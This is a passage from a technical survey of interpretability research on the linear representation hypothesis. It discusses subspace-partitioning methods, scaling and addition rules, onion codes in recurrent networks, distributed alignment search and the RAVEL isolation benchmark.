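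The clustering search tests one group of dictionary vectors at a time. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) instead tried to divide a model's whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces that are as independent as possible, using a method they call neighbor distance minimization.

The method learns a rotation of activation space and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it measures the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour among a large sample of others, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the average distance.

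Suppose three features lie in a horizontal plane and two lie along the vertical axis, and only one feature from each group can be active at a time. If one block is the plane and the other is the vertical axis, the points in the plane fall on three lines and have close neighbours. If a block instead combines the vertical axis with part of the plane, the points spread out over that block and the distances between neighbours grow.

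There is also an argument from information theory. Nearest-neighbour distances give an estimate of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Shorter distances within the blocks mean lower entropy. The total correlation between the blocks is

H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, X₂, …, X_S),

where each H is an entropy. Rotation doesn't change the last term, so lowering the entropy of the blocks lowers the total correlation, which is zero when the blocks are independent. The method thus extends the idea behind the separability index from one division of one feature to a division of the whole space.

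To choose the dimensions of the blocks, Huang and Hahn start with small equal blocks and measure the mutual information between each pair, divided by the pair's total dimension. They merge pairs for which this value exceeds a threshold, and repeat until no pair exceeds it. In an artificial network with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 features, the method separated the groups almost perfectly, into two blocks of six dimensions. In one with 64 dimensions and four groups, it came close but found five blocks.

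Huang and Hahn tested whether particular pieces of information in GPT-2 small each fell into a single block. Earlier research had shown how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and how it chooses an end year later than a given start year. For five pieces of information used in these tasks, Huang and Hahn replaced one block at a time with its contents from an altered sentence and measured the effect on the output. They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if one block has nearly all the effect.

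A large block could score well just by containing almost everything, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. A division with the full space as its only block would score 0. The averages over all the tests and all three versions were:

| Method of dividing the space | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
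| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, better of two orderings | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as good. The 0.71 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from 24 settings that they compared on these same tests. But 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56. Before the adjustments for dimension and variance, the autoencoder clusters did better on two of the five tests.

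The blocks were much larger than the weekday plane. At layer 9, the merging process divided GPT-2's 768 dimensions into 13 blocks of 32 to 128 dimensions. Replacing a 64-dimensional block that held the start year lowered the probability of valid end years by 0.297, while replacing the next most important block lowered it by 0.054. This is good evidence that the year information is concentrated in that block, but not that it needs 64 dimensions, because the merging process started with 32-dimensional blocks and could only make them larger. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that concepts with few values, such as sentiment, may occupy far smaller subspaces.

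They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1,536 dimensions. They gave the model prompts stating, for example, that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then had it complete a sentence about his prize. The model could repeat "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from its training. It normally gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time.

Huang and Hahn replaced one 256-dimensional block with its contents from a prompt about an invented person, and the model always gave that prompt's answer. The block had no such effect when the replacement came from a prompt that changed only the first mention of the name, which should disrupt copying from the prompt. A separate 64-dimensional block mattered only for copying. The division therefore distinguished between two sources of an answer, although they caution that the full mechanism is unknown.

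Huang and Hahn compare each group of mutually exclusive features to one irreducible feature in Engels and colleagues' hypothesis, because features within a group depend on each other and different groups are independent. But the mixture condition is meant to split features that never occur together. If a block holds the current word, Huang and Hahn treat it as one variable with many possible values, but the dog-breed example suggests that Engels and colleagues would treat each word as a separate feature.

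The merging rule can also join concepts that a researcher would want to keep apart. Huang and Hahn expected this for a city's country and continent, which have high mutual information because the country almost always determines the continent. The number of blocks also depends on the merging threshold. With their largest sample and longest training, a threshold of 0.02 left 9 blocks at each of the four layers they tested, and a threshold of 0.05 left 12 to 15. A threshold of zero would probably merge everything into one block.

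### Whether irreducibility limits dimension

Irreducibility excludes some subspaces that are larger than they need to be. If a researcher adds an unused dimension to the weekday plane, the new coordinate is constant and therefore independent of the others, so the enlarged feature is separable. It is also separable if the researcher adds a perpendicular direction that carries an independent concept.

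An irreducible feature can have any number of dimensions, as with points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. However the axes are rotated, the squares of the coordinates add up to a fixed total, so knowing some coordinates always narrows the possible values of the others. The probability that a point lies on any given flat slice through the sphere is zero. A sphere in 768 dimensions would therefore be a single irreducible feature that takes up all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activation space.

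The mixture index limits how many dimensions a concept with few values can have. In k dimensions, a flat slice can pass through any k points, so a concept with N equally common values has a mixture index of at least k/N. For weekdays, this minimum is 2/7 in a plane and 6/7 in six dimensions. If researchers required an index below one half, the weekday could have at most three dimensions. The same threshold would hardly limit a concept with many values, since the minimum for 50,000 equally common words in 768 dimensions would be 0.015.

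Superposition makes it even harder for irreducibility to rule out the full activation space as a single feature. Suppose an activation is the sum of many independent features with overlapping directions. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, any variable that contributes to both must be Gaussian. A rotation can therefore divide the activation into independent parts only if each non-Gaussian feature lies entirely within one part. When a network has more features than dimensions, usually no such rotation exists, so the full activation is not separable even though its features are independent.

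The mixture condition would not help much to exclude the full space as a single feature. In GPT-2 small, a flat slice through the origin has at most 767 dimensions, so it can contain at most 767 feature directions if they are in general position. With hundreds of thousands of features, few activations would lie in any one slice, and the mixture index could be low. Irreducibility therefore rules out needless grouping only when a rotation can undo it. To exclude the full space, the hypothesis also needs to include claims about how many features there are and how their subspaces combine.

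## Requirements on how subspaces combine

In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah defined a linear representation by two rules: features combine by addition, and they become stronger by scaling. Neither rule restricts dimension. On this view, the hypothesis can allow a concept to have two or two hundred dimensions without becoming empty, because a network could still break either rule.

### What addition and scaling forbid

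Under the scaling rule, multiplying a feature's vector by a positive number changes how strongly the feature is present but not what it means. Points on a feature's manifold that lie on the same ray from the origin therefore have the same meaning, and a change of meaning requires a change of angle. (Olah allows a fixed offset that moves the zero point for all features.) The weekday cluster in GPT-2 fits this description, since its radius grows with how strongly a weekday is present.

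Suppose instead that a network placed the weekdays on a circle of radius 1 and the months on a circle of radius 2 in the same plane. If each text mentioned either a day or a month, a decoder could identify the kind of word from the radius and the word itself from the angle. The containment claim would be true, because the plane would contain both concepts. But suppose Monday and January were both at zero degrees. Tuesday would then be at about 51 degrees, and doubling its vector would move it to the outer circle near March, which is at 60 degrees. The scaling rule forbids this arrangement, even though it uses only two dimensions.

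The addition rule also has consequences that a researcher can check. Suppose we average GPT-2 small's activations for each weekday in French texts, and again in English texts. If each activation is the sum of a weekday part and a language part, going from Monday to Tuesday must add the same vector in both languages:

x(Tuesday, French) − x(Monday, French) = x(Tuesday, English) − x(Monday, English).

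There are six such equations, one for each day after Monday, and each compares 768 numbers. They would generally fail if the network used an unrelated vector for each of the 14 combinations, but they don't limit the dimension of either part.

A transformer's design does not guarantee that these requirements hold. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so the activation is always a sum of layer outputs. But one layer's output can depend jointly on the day and the language, and then the sum does not separate the two concepts.

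*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), a study of image models, measures how closely activations follow the addition rule. It gives each concept value a vector, adds the vectors for the values present in an input, and calculates

R² = 1 − (squared distances from activations to these sums) / (squared distances from activations to their overall average),

with both sets of distances totalled over all inputs. A score of 1 means that the sums match every activation exactly.

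A lower score has to be compared with the score expected by chance. If the 14 averages were unrelated random vectors, the best-fitting sum would still account for about 54% of their variance, because it can match 7 of the 13 independent differences among them. With 84 combinations of weekday and month, it would account for only about 20%, so a study with more combinations is a harder test of addition.

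Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a reason to expect representations to combine concepts by addition. They set out three requirements for compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise familiar parts in new combinations. They show that, under standard training, a representation that meets all three must be a sum of one component per concept, with the components for different concepts at right angles. A network that does not meet all three could combine concepts in another way.

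### Whether one feature can fill the whole space

Neither of Olah's rules excludes a single feature that takes up the full activation space. We can write any nonzero activation x as its length multiplied by a vector of length one:

x = ‖x‖ × (x / ‖x‖).

If we call the first factor the feature's intensity and the second its value, each value has its own ray. The addition rule doesn't apply, because there is only one feature.

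A defender of the hypothesis might reply that scaling is a claim about meaning, so doubling an activation must strengthen what it represents without changing it into something else. Many language models meet part of this requirement by design. GPT-2 and the Llama models rescale an activation to a standard size before each layer processes it, so doubling the activation after the last layer leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. A network can hardly fail the requirement at that point, so meeting it there is no evidence for the hypothesis. Doubling at earlier layers does have an effect, because it makes whatever later layers add relatively smaller.

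Writing the hypothesis as a formula leaves the same gap. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one possible formula, in which a network's hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. Like the superposition hypotheses without their extra conditions, this is true of every network if a single concept may be "everything about this input". Elhage and colleagues (2022) similarly remarked that even apparently non-linear representations can count as linear "with more exotic features".

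The addition rule can therefore be tested only if researchers choose at least two concepts before looking at the activations. If they choose weekday and language, the six equations can fail. But if they may respond to a failure by merging the two into a single concept with 14 values, no equations remain. Merging every pair of concepts that fails could end with a single feature that fills the space.

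Requiring features to be nearly perpendicular would exclude the full space as soon as there was a second feature, because the second feature's vectors would lie inside the full space. But Olah describes near-orthogonality as sufficient for addition, not strictly necessary, and there are additive codes without it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways in which networks might represent relations between things. Plain addition can't do this, since adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same result whichever animal is sitting on the other. One remedy is to fix two matrices, A and B, and represent the ordered pair (x, y) as

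r = Ax + By.

If A and B are random rotations and the animals' vectors are nearly perpendicular, the rotated vectors will probably be nearly perpendicular too. An inner product with A·duck then shows whether a duck is in the first role, and an inner product with B·duck shows whether a duck is in the second.

With enough animals, each role's subspace is the full space, because the role's vectors span every dimension. Two full-dimensional features can thus combine by addition and remain readable if only a few of the possible animals are present at once. Wattenberg and Viégas write that channels of information in a transformer may overlap like this, "with no clear geometric separation between them". They also expect a sparse autoencoder to find a separate vector for the same feature in each role. The autoencoder would then describe the activation as many one-dimensional features instead of two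 full-dimensional ones, and the addition rule allows both descriptions.

### Features that encode values

Networks that compute with quantities create a problem for the scaling rule. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature lets a linear classifier detect whether something, such as the word "cat", is present. A value-coding feature lets a linear readout recover a number, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle.

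The paper found value coding in two small networks. One learned to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 112. The other learned the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities. No pair appeared more than once in the data, so the networks could not have built a circle or a map from how often items appeared together. In the second network, a linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

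Both networks relied on these directions. Removing only the value-coding subspace lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 22.4% on the map and from 100% to 3.1% on addition. Removing everything else, which made up more than 90% of the dimensions, lowered accuracy only to 93.2% on the map and 94.0% on addition.

The paper suggests that such features may be an exception to mathematical linearity. Suppose a direction encodes the cosine of an angle, and its value is 0.5, which represents 60 degrees. Doubling the value gives 1, which represents zero degrees rather than a stronger 60 degrees. Doubling it again gives 2, which is not the cosine of any angle.

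Adding dimensions can fix this. If we treat the cosine and sine as one two-dimensional feature, scaling the pair moves it along a ray without changing the angle. The same approach works for a map. A city 10 units east and 5 north of the centre could have the vector (1, 10, 5), where the first coordinate records that a city is present. Doubling the vector gives (2, 20, 10), and dividing by the first coordinate recovers the original location. The paper suggests something similar for language models, where part of a city's representation might encode its coordinates while the representation also signals that the city is present.

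But this repair conflicts with linear readout. A linear probe for the eastward coordinate would return 20 from the doubled vector, but the correct answer is 10, which is now a ratio. The feature obeys scaling only if later layers compute that ratio. The helix that GPT-J uses for whole numbers has a similar problem. In the fitted formula, doubling the vector for 7 would raise its linear part to 14, but the angle for the last digit would still correspond to 7, so the result would not represent any number.

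The months show why researchers need to know which kind of feature they have found. The paper trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words that appeared in passages of text, and the months formed a circle because neighbouring months often appeared in the same passages. "December" also helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Each month is a presence-coding feature with its own direction, so a circle need not conflict with scaling. When the networks had more dimensions, the months became closer to perpendicular and the circle faded. The paper leaves open how to tell the two kinds of feature apart in more complex models. The coordinate and cosine features make scaling doubtful as a rule for all features, but they are not evidence against addition.

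### Sequences stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks keep different pieces of information in separate subspaces. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep all information about earlier items in a single vector, the hidden state. Each network read up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols and then had to repeat them in order. During repetition, each output became the next input, so the hidden state at the end of reading had to hold the whole sequence.

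The first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace. To test it, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. Each position's subspace could be any size.

They then swapped parts of states between sequences. Suppose the network has read "f d e c" in one run and "b g a h" in another. If we copy the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 from the second state into the first, the network should output "b d a c". The swap counted as a success only if the whole output was correct.

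They also tried assigning a subspace to each pair of neighbouring tokens, and later developed an edit based on scaling. The table gives the share of sequences each method got right, averaged over five networks of each size, along with the results of linear probes that tried to read the whole sequence from the state:

| | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence, no edit | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
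| Swapping a subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swapping a subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaling-based edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The column headings show the number of dimensions in the state. The first swap is a harder test than the two edits below it, because it changed about half the positions at once, while the others changed one token at a time. But the pair swaps also failed in the two smallest networks, so the number of changes doesn't explain the failure.

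Those small networks used what Csordás and colleagues call an onion representation. A toy model that they built shows how it works. The model adds each token's vector to its memory, but multiplies the second token by 0.4, the third by 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. Let a, b and c have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the sequence "b a c", the memory is

1 × b + 0.4 × a + 0.16 × c = (0.4, 1, 0.16).

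The largest entry belongs to b, so the model outputs b. It then receives b as input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.4, 0, 0.16). Now the largest entry belongs to a, and subtracting 0.4 × a leaves only c. This also works for repeated tokens. "a a c" gives (1.4, 0, 0.16), and subtracting a once leaves 0.4 for the second a. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. All five trained versions of the toy model repeated every test sequence correctly.

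The toy memory holds every token, so the containment claim is true of the full space for each position. But the claim of separate subspaces is false. The first position can contribute a, b or c, which span all three dimensions. The second can contribute 0.4a, 0.4b or 0.4c, which span the same three. If we assigned the b axis to the first position, a swap would also carry over every later b in the sequence. If we assigned all three axes to it, the swap would replace the whole sequence. The claim fails even with no limit on the size of a subspace, because it requires that no two positions share a dimension.

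Requiring subspaces to be separate limits their total dimension. In a 64-dimensional state, perpendicular subspaces for nine positions can average at most about seven dimensions each. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use the onion code because they lack room for separate subspaces. Giving every combination of token and position its own direction would take nearly 300 directions, while the onion code needs only 30, one per token.

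Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, however. GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating still solved the task at 64 dimensions. In these networks, swapping a subspace for each pair worked 95% of the time, and a linear probe read 89% of sequences correctly. So a network that small can learn these subspaces, and the method can find them. Receiving its own outputs matters because it lets a network remove the largest layer and expose the next.

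The onion code is still roughly additive. To change the token at position j, the scaling-based edit adds

sⱼ × (new token's vector − old token's vector),

where sⱼ is a learned scaling factor for that position. At 64 dimensions, this produced the right sequence 87% of the time, and accuracy fell to 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed the terms that make the factor depend on position in a learned way. The state is therefore close to a weighted sum of token vectors, as Olah's first rule requires.

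Olah's second rule fails in the toy model, where multiplying the vector for token a by 0.4 moves a from first place to second instead of reducing its intensity. We could keep the rule by treating "a in first place" and "a in second place" as separate features that are either present or absent, but both would lie on one ray, and a ray is supposed to have a single meaning.

The scaling-based edit is weaker evidence for the onion code than the 87% suggests, because it works even better on the largest networks, which have separate subspaces. The scaling factor is a list with one number for each coordinate of the state, so the edit can make coordinates decay at different rates and imitate a network that stores positions in different places. The case for onions in small networks depends more on the failed swaps, the failed linear probes, and the networks' internal gates, which closed gradually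 and together as each sequence went on. In the largest networks, different gates closed sharply at different times.

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, found a variation on the onion code in a recurrent network trained to repeat English words. The change that each speech sound made to the network's state shrank from one position to the next, as the onion account predicts, but its direction also rotated. An edit that combined shrinking with rotation changed sounds more successfully than either the onion edit or a subspace swap, although it had fewer adjustable parameters than the onion edit. This "spiral" code also departs from the scaling rule, because the size of the change still encodes position.

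Lee and colleagues list the onion code among the counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. It is a better counterexample than the weekday circle because it remains one even when features can be subspaces instead of single directions. But it comes from small networks doing a simple task. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the code suits recall in a fixed order and doesn't allow items to be retrieved in any order. They think similar codes could appear in transformers, but did not test this.

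The failed linear probes suggest a third rule, that a linear function must recover a feature's intensity with little noise. Olah considered this requirement but was not sure that it belonged in the definition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows why later layers might need it. Suppose a linear score is positive when a feature is present and negative when it is absent, and the next layer adds two such scores to check whether both features are present. If one feature is present with a score of 10 and the other is absent with a score of −5, the sum is 5. If both are present with scores of 0.1, the sum is only 0.2, so no threshold on the sum can separate the two cases. If every score has to be close to 1 when its feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent, the sum is near 2 only when both features are present.

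The small onion networks don't satisfy this third rule, but the value-coding features do. Garg and colleagues treat linear readability as a separate part of the hypothesis. Requiring it limits dimension again, because features interfere with each other.

### Which requirements survive a change of coordinates

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* asks which of these claims depend on the coordinates used to describe activations. Suppose we replace every activation h with Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed vector. No information is lost, because we can always undo the change. The paper argues that a claim about representations should state which such changes it regards as mere redescription:

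| Allowed changes | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix and shift | Dimension, whether one subspace contains another, the dimension of their overlap |
| Rotations or reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | Also angles and right angles |
| Rotations or reflections and shifts | Also lengths and distances |

For example, suppose the weekday direction is (1, 0), the French direction is (0, 1), and A adds the second coordinate to the first. The weekday direction stays (1, 0), but the French direction becomes (1, 1), so the angle between them falls from 90 to 45 degrees. The two directions still span lines that meet only at the origin.

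The addition rule still holds after any invertible linear map A. If h = 3W(French) + 1W(formal), then Ah = 3AW(French) + 1AW(formal), with the same intensities. A shift adds a constant, which Olah's offset allows. The map also sends rays to rays, but it may not preserve near-orthogonality, which depends on how we measure angles.

This matters for the onion experiment because Csordás and colleagues searched only over rotations, which can find only perpendicular subspaces. A network whose subspaces aren't perpendicular might fail their test. But that can't explain the toy model, because a and 0.4a stay on the same ray under any invertible linear map. For the small GRUs, the failed linear probes are better evidence than the rotation search, since an invertible linear map doesn't change what a linear readout can recover.

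Some changes of coordinates come from the network's design. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their inner product. If the query is (2, 1) and the key is (1, 1), the result is 3. Halving the query's second coordinate and doubling the key's gives (2, 0.5) and (1, 2), and the result is still 3. A network with its weights changed in this way produces the same outputs, but the angle between the keys (1, 1) and (1, 0) rises from 45 to 63 degrees. The paper concludes that such angles are not properties of the function the network computes. This change does not affect the activations passed between layers, so it doesn't rule out requiring subspaces there to be nearly orthogonal.

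The paper measures the strength of a claim by the largest set of changes under which it remains true. That can't be the only measure, because the claim that the full space contains the weekday remains true under every invertible map. The paper notes a related problem when there are few inputs. If two models each have 768 dimensions and we record linearly independent activations from each for 700 texts, some invertible matrix maps one model's activations exactly onto the other's. A comparison that ignores differences an invertible matrix can remove would therefore count any two such models as equivalent on those texts.

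Researchers could exclude the full space without relying on angles by requiring that the subspaces of different features meet only at the origin, a property that every invertible linear map preserves. The full space would fail as soon as there was a second feature, but little else would. In GPT-2 small, two random 384-dimensional subspaces almost always meet only at the origin, and they can do so even if some of their directions are nearly parallel. Requiring near-orthogonality would exclude far more, but researchers would have to justify how they measure angles.

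## Causal tests of whether a subspace carries one concept and no other

A subspace can meet every geometric requirement so far and still have no effect on the network's output. Researchers test for an effect with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copy part of the source's activation into the base run, and let that run continue. If a subspace stores the weekday and nothing else, copying its contents from a run on a text about Friday into a run on a text about Monday should make the network continue as if the day were Friday. It should also leave the network's handling of the rest of the Monday text unchanged, which requires a separate test.

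### Rotating, swapping and rotating back

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace to copy. It needs a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows, because the hypothesis predicts what each swap should do. The method has five steps:

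1. Choose a layer, a position in the input and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Rotate the base activation and the source activation with the same matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish the run.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

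If P is the projection onto the chosen subspace, steps 2 to 4 amount to

x(new) = x(base) + P(x(source) − x(base)).

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so the input (0, 1) produces the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). The network adds the two numbers, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Suppose we want to replace only the first input of (0, 1) with the first input of (1, 1), which should give "true". Copying the first number of the activation for (1, 1) into the activation for (0, 1) gives (0.60, 0.94). The result is −0.26, so the network outputs "false". Rotating both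 activations by −20 degrees first recovers the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The result is 0.08, so the network outputs "true".

When k = d, the swap replaces the whole activation, so the choice of rotation makes no difference. If the researcher checks only whether the output changes to the source's answer, a high score shows that the information passes through that layer and position, but not how the activation stores it.

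The full swap can fail if the predicted answer also depends on the base. In the tiny network, replacing the first input of (1, 0) with the first input of (1, 1) should leave the answer at "false", but replacing the whole activation changes it to "true". A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence when the test includes something that the swap must leave unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues' main experiment includes such a check. They trained a small network to take four objects and output "true" when the first pair and the last pair either both match or both don't. The objects A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D give "true", while A, B, C, C gives "false". They hypothesized that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. After swapping the left pair's result, the correct answer depends on the left pair in the source and the right pair in the base. If matching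 and non-matching pairs are equally common, swapping the whole activation would give the correct answer only half the time, no better than guessing.

In a network with 16 units per layer, accuracy at the first layer was 88% with one dimension for each pair's result, 97% with two, and 100% with eight. Groups of individual units, without rotation, reached at most 73%. These are the best of three training runs, measured on the same data that trained the rotation, so they are probably somewhat too high. Eight dimensions for each result fill the layer, but the 100% score is still informative because each swap replaced only half of the layer.

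### Choosing the number of dimensions

In distributed alignment search, the researcher chooses the subspace's dimension, k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the standard approach as training a separate rotation for each of several sizes and keeping the one with the best result. The chosen subspace may therefore be much larger than another that does almost as well.

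A large subspace can pass the swap test because it contains more than the concept. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The first implies the second because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the implication, so not owning a car implies not owning a taxi.

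Geiger and colleagues tested the hypothesis that BERT stores two yes-or-no results, whether the sentences contain a negation and whether one word implies the other. At layer 9, accuracy was 96% with 64-dimensional subspaces and 100% with 256-dimensional ones. But they then split the subspace for word implication into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with accuracies of 97–98%. The subspace stored the two words, from which a later layer could compute the relation, so they describe it as a "data structure" rather than a representation of the relation.

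The same attempt failed for the object-matching network. Searching the left pair's subspace for the first object's identity gave 50–51%, about chance. So the object-matching network seems to have stored the result of the comparison, while BERT stored the information needed to make one. The first swap test alone did not distinguish the two cases.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the search over sizes with a learned boundary, in a version they call Boundless DAS. Instead of either swapping a coordinate or leaving it alone, the method mixes the base and source values, with a weight between 0 and 1 for the source. For a variable whose coordinates lie between boundaries b₁ and b₂, the weight on coordinate i is

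σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β),

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and β = 1, the weight is about 0.99 on coordinate 5, 0.5 on coordinate 10 and 0.01 on coordinate 15. Because the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries while it learns the rotation. Training gradually lowers β until the edges are sharp, and the final test uses only weights of 0 and 1.

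Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that follows written instructions and has 4,096 dimensions. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that would solve the task:

| Hypothesis about what the model stores | Best swap accuracy |
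|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% |
| The midpoint of the price range | 70% |
| The price range as a whole | 72% |

A random rotation would score about 50% on the first two hypotheses and 60% on the last two, so the last two did only slightly better than their baseline. An alignment trained on one price range also reached 95% on another, which suggests that the subspace didn't depend on particular prices.

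In the successful cases, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the dimensions, or roughly 205 to 410. Accuracy stayed stable as the boundary shrank, so most of the activation was unnecessary. But each variable has only two values, which a single direction could in principle represent. The objective Wu and colleagues state depends only on the output, so it doesn't directly reward a smaller subspace. The 5–10% was therefore enough, but a smaller subspace might have worked too.

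Geiger and colleagues also checked their search by running it on untrained networks. When the networks were small, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. It rose when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search had many more accidental patterns to choose from. Wu and colleagues got up to 69% on an untrained model of Alpaca's size, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. So even a search restricted to rotations can find something in a random network, but the subspaces they found did not carry over to new prompts, scoring 0% when the instructions or the price range changed.

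### Moving the weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues used a much smaller subspace in their test of the weekday and month circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and changed the activation for the word "Monday".

They first reduced the activations for that word to their top five principal components, to avoid overfitting. They then fitted a linear probe from those components to the cosine and sine of the day's angle on a circle. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the probe's output to Friday's point on the circle, using only the label "Friday" rather than an activation copied from a run about Friday. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems.

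The averaging was meant to remove any backup copies of the day that a model may have outside the circle, since these could interfere with the edit. The rest of the problem survives because the number of days comes earlier in the prompt, and later positions can still get it from there.

In each of the 49 weekday problems, Engels and colleagues substituted the six other days, for a total of 294 interventions. In each of the 144 month problems, they substituted the 11 other months, for another 1,584. They measured how much the model's score for the new answer rose relative to its score for the original one. They compared intervening on the circle with replacing the whole activation, replacing only the top five components, and setting the whole activation to its average.

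In the early layers, editing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. Replacing the whole activation is the case k = d, and it is useful here because it shows how large an effect is possible at that layer and position. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final word of the prompt.

The circle was also usually better than the top five components, although those contain the circle's plane. But the comparison is uneven, because Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation only for the circle. When they replaced the five components, they left the other dimensions unchanged, and any backup copies of "Monday" there could still affect the answer. The circle's advantage may therefore come from the averaging.

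They also tested points that don't correspond to any weekday, at 100 angles and at distances from the centre between 0 and 2. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits Olah's rule that points on the same ray should have the same meaning, and it would be hard to explain if the seven days were unrelated points.

The probe was fitted to a circle in calendar order, so the fitting itself might have produced the circle. Two further results make this less likely. Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment at layer 8 of Mistral 7B using the plane from their sparse-autoencoder search, which used no weekday labels. On average, the new answer outscored the original by 2.01, compared with 2.58 using the plane that the probe chose. They then applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6. With the autoencoder plane, the new answer was still ahead by 2.32, while the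 other probe had essentially no effect, with the original answer ahead by 0.03. Fitting a circle to the days in scrambled order would be another useful control, like the scrambled helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried for whole numbers.

These experiments are strong evidence that editing two dimensions is enough to change which day the model uses, but they don't show that the plane encodes only the day. Averaging the rest of the activation removes other information at that position, and the tasks had no second concept that the edit should have left unchanged.

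### Changing a city's country but not its language

A test of isolation changes one concept and checks that others stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, built from five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has several attributes. Each of the 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

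Suppose a researcher has a candidate subspace for "continent". They give the model a prompt asking for the continent of Paris, and replace the subspace's contents with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement in a prompt about what people in Paris speak, where the model should still answer "French". The benchmark gives each subspace three scores:

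- Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.
- Isolation is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.
- The disentanglement score is the average of cause and isolation.

Swapping the whole activation should do well on cause and badly on isolation, since it replaces every attribute stored there. Huang and colleagues included this as a baseline in their tests on Llama 2 7B, a model with 4,096 dimensions. The disentanglement scores were as follows, with one column for entities and another for prompts that had not appeared in training:

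| Method of choosing what to swap | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe trained for erasure | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected individual units | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Distributed alignment search, trained on cause and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

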